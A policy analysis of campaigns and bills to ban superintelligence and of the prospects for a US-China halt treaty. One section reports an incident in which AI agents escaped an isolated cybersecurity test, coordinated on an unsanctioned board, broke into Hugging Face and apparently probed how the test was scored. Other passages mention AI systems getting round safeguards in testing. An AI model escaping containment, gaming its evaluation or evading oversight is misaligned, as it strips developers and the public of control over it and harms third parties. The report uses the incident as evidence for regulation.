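PauseAI has less faith in summits than it once did. Its protests are meant to show politicians that voters care, and its British branch also lobbies them directly. In written evidence on a cybersecurity bill, PauseAI UK (2026) reported that it had helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025 and had coordinated a letter signed by more than 60 politicians. The signatories wanted developers to keep the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul, which is a much weaker demand than asking governments to stop them.

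ControlAI assumes that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence. Its staff brief them, ask them to support a public statement, and then help the willing ones with debates, amendments and bills. In August 2026, ControlAI said it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024.

The groups have made the most progress in Britain. ControlAI began contacting parliamentarians without introductions in December 2024. A year later more than 100 supported the campaign, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. The number had reached 125 by 5 May 2026, according to an outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. ControlAI gained these supporters from just over 160 meetings, which is a very good rate, although lawmakers who agree to such a meeting are probably already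 sympathetic. Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two Houses, so about 7% of MPs supported the campaign. The other 32 sat in devolved legislatures, which cannot make treaties.

The members signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for Britain to deliver its promised "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't mention a ban or a treaty, so a member could sign it and still want British companies to build more capable models under licence.

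Some parliamentarians want more. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In Canada, more than 30 lawmakers supported ControlAI's campaign by August. Miotti wrote in June that the British and Canadian supporters were calling for binding limits "up to a ban", a phrase that could include members who want much weaker limits.

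### A bill with some of the machinery

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill written by ControlAI to ban superintelligence in Britain. The May text of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is the closest any legislature has come to the contents of a blueprint, though Parliament may eventually debate a different version.

Companies that supply large amounts of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers, recording how much each one used and why. Inspectors could enter business premises at short notice and test AI systems there. The home secretary could order a developer to stop work. Anyone who developed superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

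The bill relies on four "precursor skills" (hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons) rather than a limit in FLOP. If a developer's work materially improved one of these skills, a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had not properly considered the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. Nearly every new general-purpose model is better at hacking than the last, so a strict court could stop most frontier development.

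The bill also prohibits AI systems from doing AI research unless a person approves the aims and methods before each important stage. This rule is clearer than the ban in *A Narrow Path* on AIs that improve other AIs.

Part 5 of the bill would require the government to seek a worldwide ban with "verification, inspection and enforcement arrangements". Ministers would have to hold an international meeting every six months and publish their negotiating aims in their first yearly report. The bill names only the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as partners (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). China would fall under "other states" that the minister considers appropriate, whereas MIRI's first stage begins with China.

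Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of it. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The G20 is a sensible choice because the United States and China both belong to it. The letter's signatories endorsed far more than the people who signed ControlAI's statement, though there were fewer of them.

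The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the next debate on it for 13 November, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that members often propose such bills to draw attention to an issue. Sobel had already tried a smaller measure with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister shut down data centres in an emergency, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, and more than ten MPs supported it.

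In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The bill would also make seeking international agreements US policy, but it doesn't specify their terms. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a low threshold for superintelligence, defining it as AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The day the bill was announced, OpenAI released a model that its president thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill could therefore outlaw a product already on sale if he was right.

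*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna has planned a narrower bill, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. The ban resembles ControlAI's prohibition on AIs that improve other AIs, although several other groups have asked for the same thing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In his June article, published before the attack, Miotti supported his case by quoting the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. He called an international ban "a tall order" but pointed out that people once said the same of nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. However, nine countries have built or kept nuclear weapons since then, and a halt treaty would fail if even one country built superintelligence.

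In July campaigners got a more vivid example when AI agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated for a cybersecurity test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, whose *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the agents' messages at length as a reason for the bill.

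ControlAI kept campaigning with other news about OpenAI. In August, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) publicised a report that the company had disbanded the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. MIRI's president called on readers to heed the warning signs in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026). On 23 September, Miotti told readers of TIME that governments should ban superintelligence "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

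The attack is good evidence that a leading developer could lose control of its agents and not notice. It gives less support to a cap on new training. The agents ran on models that OpenAI had already trained, and MIRI's draft would leave existing models in use, so a cap would not prevent a repeat. Inspectors who monitored how data centres used their chips might have had a better chance of catching the attack. Campaigners can fairly reply that a more capable system might do much more harm after a similar escape.

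After the attack, policy moved somewhat, at least in what politicians proposed. Sanders and Casar cited the attack when they announced their bill. Sobel's bill was already in draft in May, so the attack did not inspire it, though it may have made politicians more receptive to it. ControlAI's published count of British supporters was "over 125" in August, about the same as in May, and the British government still refused a ban in September. Any change in public opinion is harder to detect, because a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute had already found 64% support for a prohibition.

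### A week at the United Nations

The strongest official reaction came when the UN General Assembly met in September. On 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The same day, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Their declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got round safeguards in testing.

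The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the leaders wanted binding safety measures. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a new UN-backed institution. These measures are based on the assumption that companies will keep building frontier models. A new institution might resemble PauseAI's proposed agency, but the leaders did not ask for one that could refuse permission to train models.

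On 22 September the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The next day the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

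| Date in 2026 | Who | What they endorsed | Closest part of a blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 125 British parliamentarians | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | None in particular |
| June | More than 30 Canadian lawmakers | Binding limits, up to a ban | The general prohibition |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar | A ban, a pause and a search for agreements | ControlAI's national regulator |
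| 11 September | More than 70 MPs and peers | Sobel's bill and an international agreement | Registers of computing power, inspections, limits on AI doing AI research |
| 21 September | 22 countries | Human control, mandatory tests and incident reports | PauseAI's tests before release, without its halt |

### Too much, too early?

British ministers think it is too soon to legislate against superintelligence. In December 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, but that the possibility must be taken seriously and the government's AI Security Institute would build up the evidence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By July 2026 the government was preparing a law to make regulation better for growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Governments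 normally gather evidence before they legislate, but this works badly if the decisive evidence is a system that nobody can switch off.

Other critics think the campaign has the wrong target. Axios reported the view that talk of an AI apocalypse is another form of hype for the industry, and that society should address the harm AI does to people now. This is partly true, because a company gains prestige when politicians call its product too powerful to control. But a permanent ban on that product would make little sense as a way to promote it.

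Allies of the campaign sometimes ask for less than a treaty. In his response to the UN meetings, Aguirre called on every country to license developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also wanted countries to bar companies that would not comply from their markets. Any government could start on these measures without waiting for Beijing or Washington. ControlAI, by contrast, distrusts partial measures.

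Scher and colleagues accept that neither superpower was concerned enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They wrote their draft anyway because leaders who suddenly wanted one would need measures ready to negotiate and adopt quickly. In a Lords debate on 29 January (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a speaker offered a British precedent. In the 1980s Mary Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos in the laboratory, long before anyone could keep them alive that long. The rule became a model for other countries. But it restricted almost no research at the time, whereas a ban on superintelligence would stop work that companies are already paying for.

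Chernobyl is a closer test of the argument for preparation. The IAEA had published guidelines on warning neighbours about nuclear accidents and helping each other afterwards, and most governments had ignored them. After the reactor exploded in April 1986, negotiators turned them into two treaties within five months. Both placed only modest demands on governments. The leaders at the UN in September 2026 also made modest requests, for tests and incident reports, so the hotlines and advance notices in MIRI's first two stages have a better chance of early use than its fifteen articles.

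## Could the United States and China accept such a treaty?

As of early December 2026, neither government is ready to accept a halt treaty. The United States and China have agreed to hold regular talks about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. But President Trump rejects international regulation, and President Xi's calls for safeguards stop well short of a ban. A treaty would become realistic only if both leaders thought that superintelligence was more dangerous than losing the race to build it, and that inspectors would detect cheating in time.

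### What each side would lose

The United States would give up its lead in AI, and Scher and colleagues also expect costs to industry and financial markets. American companies have built data centres expecting each generation of models to be better than the last. Under MIRI's draft, they could still sell their existing models but would have little reason to keep expanding. The government also values the lead for security reasons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used for cyberattacks.

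China would give up its chance to catch up. MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, and the best are American. Chinese companies could not train anything to match them, because the new models would exceed the limit. If the Council also capped chip production, Huawei could not grow to NVIDIA's size. Beijing could reasonably describe this as a freeze imposed while it was behind. China has refused to join American and Russian nuclear arms talks on similar grounds, saying its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

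In return, China would get an equal vote on the Council and probably better access to chips. The CTB would normally approve chip sales between members, whereas the United States currently allows China to buy nothing more advanced than the H200, NVIDIA's second-tier AI chip. Both countries would have to reveal where their computing power is and what they use it for, which they now hide from each other.

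### When would a halt be worth it?

A simple model shows how the decision depends on a leader's view of the risk. Suppose a country gains 100 points if it wins the race and loses 50 if its rival wins. If superintelligence causes a catastrophe, each country loses 1,000 points, whoever built it. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A mutual halt counts as zero. The table gives the average result for one country at three levels of risk.

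| What the two countries do | 1% risk of catastrophe | 5% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races, its rival halts | 89 | 45 | −10 |
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 15 | −26 | −78 |
| It halts, its rival races | −60 | −98 | −145 |

At 5%, for example, a country that races alone has a 95% chance of gaining 100 points and a 5% chance of losing 1,000, for an average gain of 45 points.

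A leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% prefers a mutual race to a mutual halt, so no inspection system could make the treaty attractive. At 5%, both countries prefer a mutual halt, but each would do better still by cheating while the other obeyed. At 10%, cheating is no longer worthwhile, because the cheating country would probably lose more from a catastrophe than it gained from winning. With these numbers, a mutual halt becomes better than a mutual race at a risk of about 2.4%, and cheating stops being worthwhile at about 9%.

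Inspections matter most between those two levels. Suppose that when inspectors catch a country cheating in time, its rival resumes racing and both end up with −26. At a 5% risk, cheating then leaves a country worse off on average if the chance of being caught in time is above 63%. Sanctions would lower that threshold. MIRI could have raised the odds of timely detection by requiring states to scrap their AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft lets states keep the chips, so other states would have much less time to respond to cheating.

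Even leaders who accept the danger need to trust each other. At a 10% risk of extinction, a leader who must choose without knowing what the rival will do should halt only if at least 87% sure that the rival will halt too. If losing the race seemed as bad as extinction, the required confidence would rise to 98%. Fear of the rival makes a mutual halt more valuable but also harder to reach. An agreement that let each side watch the other and resume development quickly would reduce the confidence needed.

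The leading country has less reason to stop. If one country had an 80% chance of winning the race, it would prefer a mutual halt only if the risk from superintelligence were above about 6.5%, while its rival would prefer a halt even if superintelligence were perfectly safe. This fits the public positions of late 2026, when the leader resisted limits and the challenger asked for safeguards. But a country that expects to overtake its rival will also want to keep going.

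The values in the model are invented, and the dispute is mainly about what they should be. The AI Futures Project, for instance, does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, which would make winning worth less. It also thinks that even a safe superintelligence could leave a handful of people in effective control of the world, which a president might not consider a national victory.

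### Washington's position

Trump has become slightly less dismissive of the danger from AI, but his position on regulation has hardly changed. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. When he met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

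US officials accept dialogue with China about AI but reject global governance of it. During Xi's state visit in September, the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The administration has asked the G20 not to govern AI, which is a setback for the British parliamentarians who want to pursue a ban there.

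The word "superintelligence" could also cause confusion. Trump and Xi agreed in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An American official may therefore think a treaty to ban superintelligence would ban AI in general, including products that millions of Americans use. Campaigners would have to explain the difference before arguing for the treaty.

The US government is stricter about AI at home than its diplomacy suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious bills in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. The White House has also given leading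 developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The administration already accepts part of ControlAI's licensing plan by reviewing models before release, but none of these measures would stop training across the industry.

Only the bill by Sanders and Casar, which they unveiled on 23 September, would ban superintelligence outright. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. None of that month's AI bills, including the proposed ban, had a date for a vote when Stanciuc (2026) surveyed them in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill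 on Wednesday*.

American chip policy is a reason to doubt that the United States would accept a treaty. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the rule's effective date as 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. The rule is meant to keep computing power from China, while MIRI's plan would have China help manage the world's supply. The two aims are partly compatible, because officials who enforce the rule must learn who uses large data centres, and treaty inspectors would need the same information. But an American government that believes the controls are working has less reason to trade them away.

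### Sixty-seven senators

Under the US Constitution, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, or 67 if all 100 vote. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a halt treaty would need substantial support from both parties.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the best guide, because it also let foreign inspectors into private companies. The Senate approved it 74 to 26 in April 1997, more than four years after the United States signed it, and attached 28 conditions. One forbids inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. A law passed the next year lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If senators added similar terms to a halt treaty, China would want them too, and inspections might then miss the sites that mattered most.

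Two years later, the Senate rejected a worldwide ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests. Opponents of a halt treaty could make the same argument about small clusters of chips, and they would have better evidence, since MIRI itself expects clusters near its proposed limit to be hard to find.

A president could try the easier route used in 1972, when Congress approved the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles by ordinary majorities in both chambers because that agreement was not a formal treaty. MIRI's choice of the word "agreement" would suit this route. Congress would still have to pass laws to punish forbidden research and compensate companies for their chips. The next president could also withdraw, as Trump did from the nuclear agreement with Iran, and Beijing would know this when deciding how much to concede.

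### Beijing's position

Chinese officials speak more readily than American ones about losing control of AI. China's 2024 national safety framework lists the risk that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take power from people. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had made a similar appeal at the White House in September, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

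This language is compatible with a halt but is not a request for one. A government can keep AI "under human control" by testing it, licensing it or putting an official in charge of it, while its companies build more capable systems. Xi has not publicly proposed a limit on training or offered to open Chinese data centres to foreign inspectors.

China's own governance plans put more emphasis on developing countries. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and China offered to host it in Shanghai. Both plans promise developing countries a larger say and better access to the technology. MIRI's Council would give China far more power than either plan, but China would have to explain to its partners in Africa and Asia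 why they had no vote. PauseAI's broader agency would be easier for China to defend in public, although its coalition veto could be used against China.

Chinese companies have responded to American chip controls mainly by building their own supply. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 and guessed that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own. For now, a treaty could therefore offer China something it lacks, but the offer will be worth less if Chinese factories improve.

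The dispute over distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's output, has added to the mistrust. In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique, according to Reuters. The dispute also matters for a halt treaty, because the two governments would have to agree on whether distillation counts towards the training limit.

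### What they have agreed so far

The two governments have begun something like the first stages of MIRI's scenario. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both confirmed the incident channel after the September summit and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Before the next meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The White House fact sheet on the September deal does not define an incident, so it is unclear whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would count if it stayed within one country.

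According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes beyond the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work, and Xinhua mentioned human control of AI but not a military agreement in its account of the meeting.

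The understanding also concerns who gives the order, while a halt treaty would restrict the AI itself. Each army could comply with it and still buy the most capable system available. The understanding is indirectly useful for a treaty because, if the two governments can agree on what human involvement means and show that they practise it, they will have some experience of making checkable promises about AI.

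### The clauses each would resist

| Provision | Likely American objection | Likely Chinese objection |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign inspectors | Companies could lose trade secrets to their main rivals | American officials would enter sites that also serve the state and the Party |
| Military data centres | Inspectors might learn how the armed forces and spy agencies use AI | The same, with more to fear because American forces are stronger |
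| Research interviews | The Constitution protects the right to stay silent and, often, to publish | A candid answer to an American official could reveal state secrets |
| Authorised force | Senators would have to accept that China might claim a right to strike American territory | It conflicts with China's long-held principle of non-interference |

Inspections may be the easiest of these problems to solve. Both countries already admit international inspectors to chemical plants and some nuclear sites. MIRI's plan goes further and would have each country's officials inspect the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. China has never had such a treaty with the United States, so it would have to accept all at once the kind of inspections that Moscow took decades to accept.

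Research interviews would probably yield less in China than in the United States. China widened its anti-espionage law in 2023 to cover more kinds of information related to national security. A researcher in Beijing who told an American interviewer about a secret project would take a great risk, especially with a Chinese official in the room, as MIRI's draft may allow. UN inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, when many scientists refused to speak to them without a witness or a tape recorder. American researchers could also refuse to answer, but they could talk to journalists afterwards. American officials would notice the imbalance and might conclude that only their side was open to inspection in practice.

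Neither government is likely to accept the clause on force as written. Removing it would make the treaty much easier to defend in the Senate and in Beijing.

### Taiwan's factories

Any halt treaty has to cover Taiwan, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and opposes anything that treats it as a state. MIRI's draft would therefore bring Taiwan in through a special arrangement instead of making it an ordinary party.

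Beijing tolerates two existing arrangements that show how this could work. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a status that implies nothing about sovereignty. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites for decades under a 1971 agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency. The nuclear example is closer because it involves inspectors, sensitive technology and an American role.

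Beijing might see a similar arrangement for chips as a harmless technical measure, or it might object that permanent American inspectors at TSMC would strengthen Washington's presence in Taiwan. It might also insist on signing on Taiwan's behalf, which Taipei would refuse. But MIRI's plan relies on Chinese inspectors as well as American ones. If Chinese officials worked inside TSMC's factories, Beijing could present this at home as a first exercise of authority over Taiwan, and many Taiwanese would fear that it was. Inspectors from third countries, or from the CTB alone, would be safer.

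Taiwan would also lose some protection. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips discourages an attack. A cap on AI chip production would reduce that need and cost TSMC a great deal of business, and Taiwan would have no vote on the cap.

A larger danger is that Taiwan becomes part of the bargain. If Washington wanted a halt more than Beijing did, Beijing could ask for concessions on Taiwan in return. Trump has said that arms sales to the island can be "a very good negotiating chip" with China (Heritage Foundation, 2026), and in September a White House review was still holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion. Heritage expected China to seek further delay and to press the United States to move closer to China's position on Taiwan. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen to keep "doing the right thing" on Taiwan, and that Trump said the United States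 does not support its independence.

Disagreement over Taiwan can also stop unrelated talks. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States to protest US arms sales to Taiwan. If a halt treaty were in force, a similar protest could keep inspectors out for months.

### How a promise could fail inside China

Even if Xi signed a treaty, Chinese companies might not all obey it. The hackathon critique of ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* examines how a treaty would be carried out in China, from the central government down to regulators, local officials and AI companies. Besides weak regulators and protective local governments, it describes how a company could train several models below the licensing limit, partly on smuggled chips, and then combine them into a more capable system. The company's own safety committee would approve each model, and the regulator, relying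 on the committee's paperwork, would miss the combined system.

The critique supports this scenario with the case of Pinduoduo, a large online retailer whose app exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. Nobody inside the company had the independence or technical knowledge to stop it. The case is good evidence that a Chinese company's internal checks can fail, but Western companies have had similar scandals. The scenario's technical part is less convincing, because separately trained models do not simply add up to one large model. MIRI's rule that chips working on the same task count as one cluster would also cover some of these schemes.

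The essay's remedies would work through China's existing political system. Communist Party committees already sit inside many technology companies and could enforce the rules from the top. Studies of China's food-safety system have linked greater Party involvement to better regulatory transparency. International staff could enter local sites as technical advisers, which would let them observe local officials without publicly accusing anyone. If China's central government wanted a halt, it might enforce one faster than the US government could, because no court could overturn the order. But Party committees could be just as effective at hiding a project the leadership wanted, so the remedies would work against disobedient companies but not against a dishonest state.

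According to the critique, China's interest in complying is likely to weaken over time. A country that needs foreign chips has a strong reason to comply, because it would lose them if caught cheating. That threat disappears once the country can make its own. The United States is already close to that position, and the critique acknowledges that Washington and the leading American companies may currently be the bigger obstacle. It also warns that assuming Chinese bad faith before negotiations start could help produce it.

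### Does it matter who wrote the draft?

All three plans come from private Western groups, but private authorship has not stopped earlier drafts from becoming law.

| Treaty | Role of private groups | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions, 1949 | The International Committee of the Red Cross, a private Swiss body, prepared the drafts | Both joined |
| Convention on trade in endangered species, 1973 | A conservation union of governments and private groups prepared the early drafts | Both joined |
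| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Campaigners pressed for it and helped to shape a text that Austria drafted | Neither joined |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Lawyers, doctors and scientists wrote a model treaty in 1997; states later negotiated a different text | Neither joined |

Great powers accepted the first two treaties because they had to give up little that they valued. They stayed out of the other two, which would have taken away weapons they wanted to keep. The mine ban still did a lot of good without them because mines were mostly killing people in countries that joined. A halt treaty without the United States and China would do almost no good, so the mine ban campaign is a better model for attracting public attention than for persuading superpowers.

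The drafts' Western authorship could matter more in Beijing. Chinese officials asked to freeze AI while American models are ahead will want to know who wrote the terms. MIRI's proposed two-member Council would ease some of their suspicion by giving China an equal vote, but Chinese experts would trust the inspection rules more if they had helped design them.

American and Chinese researchers could test monitoring at one civilian data centre in each country long before either government supported a halt. The trial would resemble a 1986 project in which the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install earthquake monitors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, without the American government's involvement. The project showed that Soviet authorities would let foreigners collect data beside a highly secret site, which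 many in Washington had doubted.

### What the public would support

American polls show wide support for caution, but the results depend heavily on the wording. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of about 2,000 American adults, 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it. The question did not mention a treaty with China, foreign inspectors or the loss of an American lead.

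Two surveys of Americans from April 2023, both about a proposed six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems, show how much wording can matter. YouGov found 69% support among more than 20,000 adults. Rethink Priorities, a research group, gave more weight to opposing views in its wording and found 51% support among about 2,400. The lower figure is the more useful guide for a senator deciding on a halt treaty, because voters would have heard months of arguments against it by then. Even that figure only measures support for a short pause.

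Comparable evidence from China is scarce. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese samples are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. The question was also about ordinary products, and people who like those may still fear superintelligence. Chinese leaders do not need to win a vote on a treaty, but they would have to explain to an optimistic public why a promising industry had to stop growing.

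### Optimists and sceptics

Experts in both countries disagree about where the current talks could lead. In an analysis of the May summit in Beijing, Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for Chinese-American cooperation on AI "promising" and says the meeting helped bring AI into a more practical strategic dialogue. Some senior Chinese scientists go much further. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction. These scientists could give Beijing a respectable Chinese case for a halt, although their views are not government policy.

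Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said at a conference in Paris in 2025 that worsening relations between the two countries were hindering efforts to manage AI's risks. Relations have since improved, at least on the surface. But Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the two leaders' November meeting.

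American specialists have reasons for doubt too. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments, treats the promise of the new channels as uncertain. In *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, the Washington research institute CSIS thinks Beijing wants a stable relationship mainly to prevent new tariffs and export controls and to gain time. If so, China has more reason to keep the AI talks going than to conclude them.

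MIRI is optimistic for a different reason. Scher and colleagues think that leaders would act if they understood the danger, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten them too. The payoff table supports this for a leader who puts the risk at 10%. Neither Trump nor Xi has said anything in public to suggest that he puts it that high. The two are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the known agenda is tariffs.
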